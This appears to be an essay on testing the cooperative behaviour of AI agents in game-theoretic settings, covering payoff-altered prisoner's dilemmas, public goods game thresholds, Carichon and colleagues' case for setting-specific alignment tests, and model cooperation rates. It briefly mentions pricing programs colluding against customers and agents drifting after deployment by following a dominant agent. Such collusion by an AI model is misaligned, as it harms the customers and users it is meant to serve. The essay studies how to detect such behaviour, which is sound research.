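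One check is to keep the wording of the prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs. Suppose two cooperators still get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, but if only one player cooperates, both get 2. Each player now gets more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. A model that defects because it recognises the wording would get this wrong. The designer can also keep the original payoffs and put them in an unfamiliar story, such as two farms sharing a well. If the model's choices change, it has responded to something other than the payoffs.

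It isn't always obvious which details are irrelevant. Some prompts in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tell each agent how similar its partner's decision-making is to its own, based on their answers to a benchmark. The payoffs stay the same, but similarity may be evidence about what the partner will do, so a model that cooperates more with a similar partner isn't necessarily responding to a superficial cue. Changing the partner's name or the colour of its badge is a cleaner test of whether irrelevant details affect the model's choices.

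### Whether every social setting needs its own test

Carichon and colleagues argue that an AI system's alignment depends on its social setting, so researchers should assess it in cooperative, mixed-motive and competitive interactions. They distinguish alignment with the task, human values and the preferences of particular users. In their earthquake example, agents could agree on an efficient way to deliver aid and still distribute it unfairly. They also argue that alignment can change after deployment, as agents adapt to one another or follow a dominant agent.

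Their case draws heavily on research into human groups, but some results from artificial agents support it, including two that testing in only one setting would have missed. Prosocial agents in Melting Pot did well with each other but badly with unfamiliar agents, and language models that coordinated about equally well behaved very differently in dilemmas.

A good objective needn't change with the setting, as a weight on others of just below 1 in the public goods game shows. A designer who knew that an agent had this objective wouldn't need to reassess it for each type of game. But designers usually have only a trained agent's behaviour to go on, so they have to test it in each one.

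The three categories are also too coarse to serve as a test plan. The public goods game is a dilemma at both f = 1.05 and f = 1.95, but contributing costs a selfish player 1.9 coins at the lower value and only 0.1 at the higher one. At f = 2.05 the dilemma disappears, although the payoffs have hardly changed. Testing on both sides of each point where the best action changes would reveal more than testing one example from each category.

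The "holistic alignment" that Carichon and colleagues describe requires an agent's objectives to align with those of other agents while respecting users' values and human well-being. But in competition, as they define it, one side can succeed only if the other fails, so rivals' objectives can't fully align. Agreement between agents can also be harmful, as when pricing programs collude against customers. Carichon and colleagues recognise collusion as a risk and accept that some conflicts will require trade-offs, but a tester would still need to know whose interests come first.

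In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, so a company that replaced one with the other would need to repeat its tests, even if the task, partners and payoffs stayed the same.
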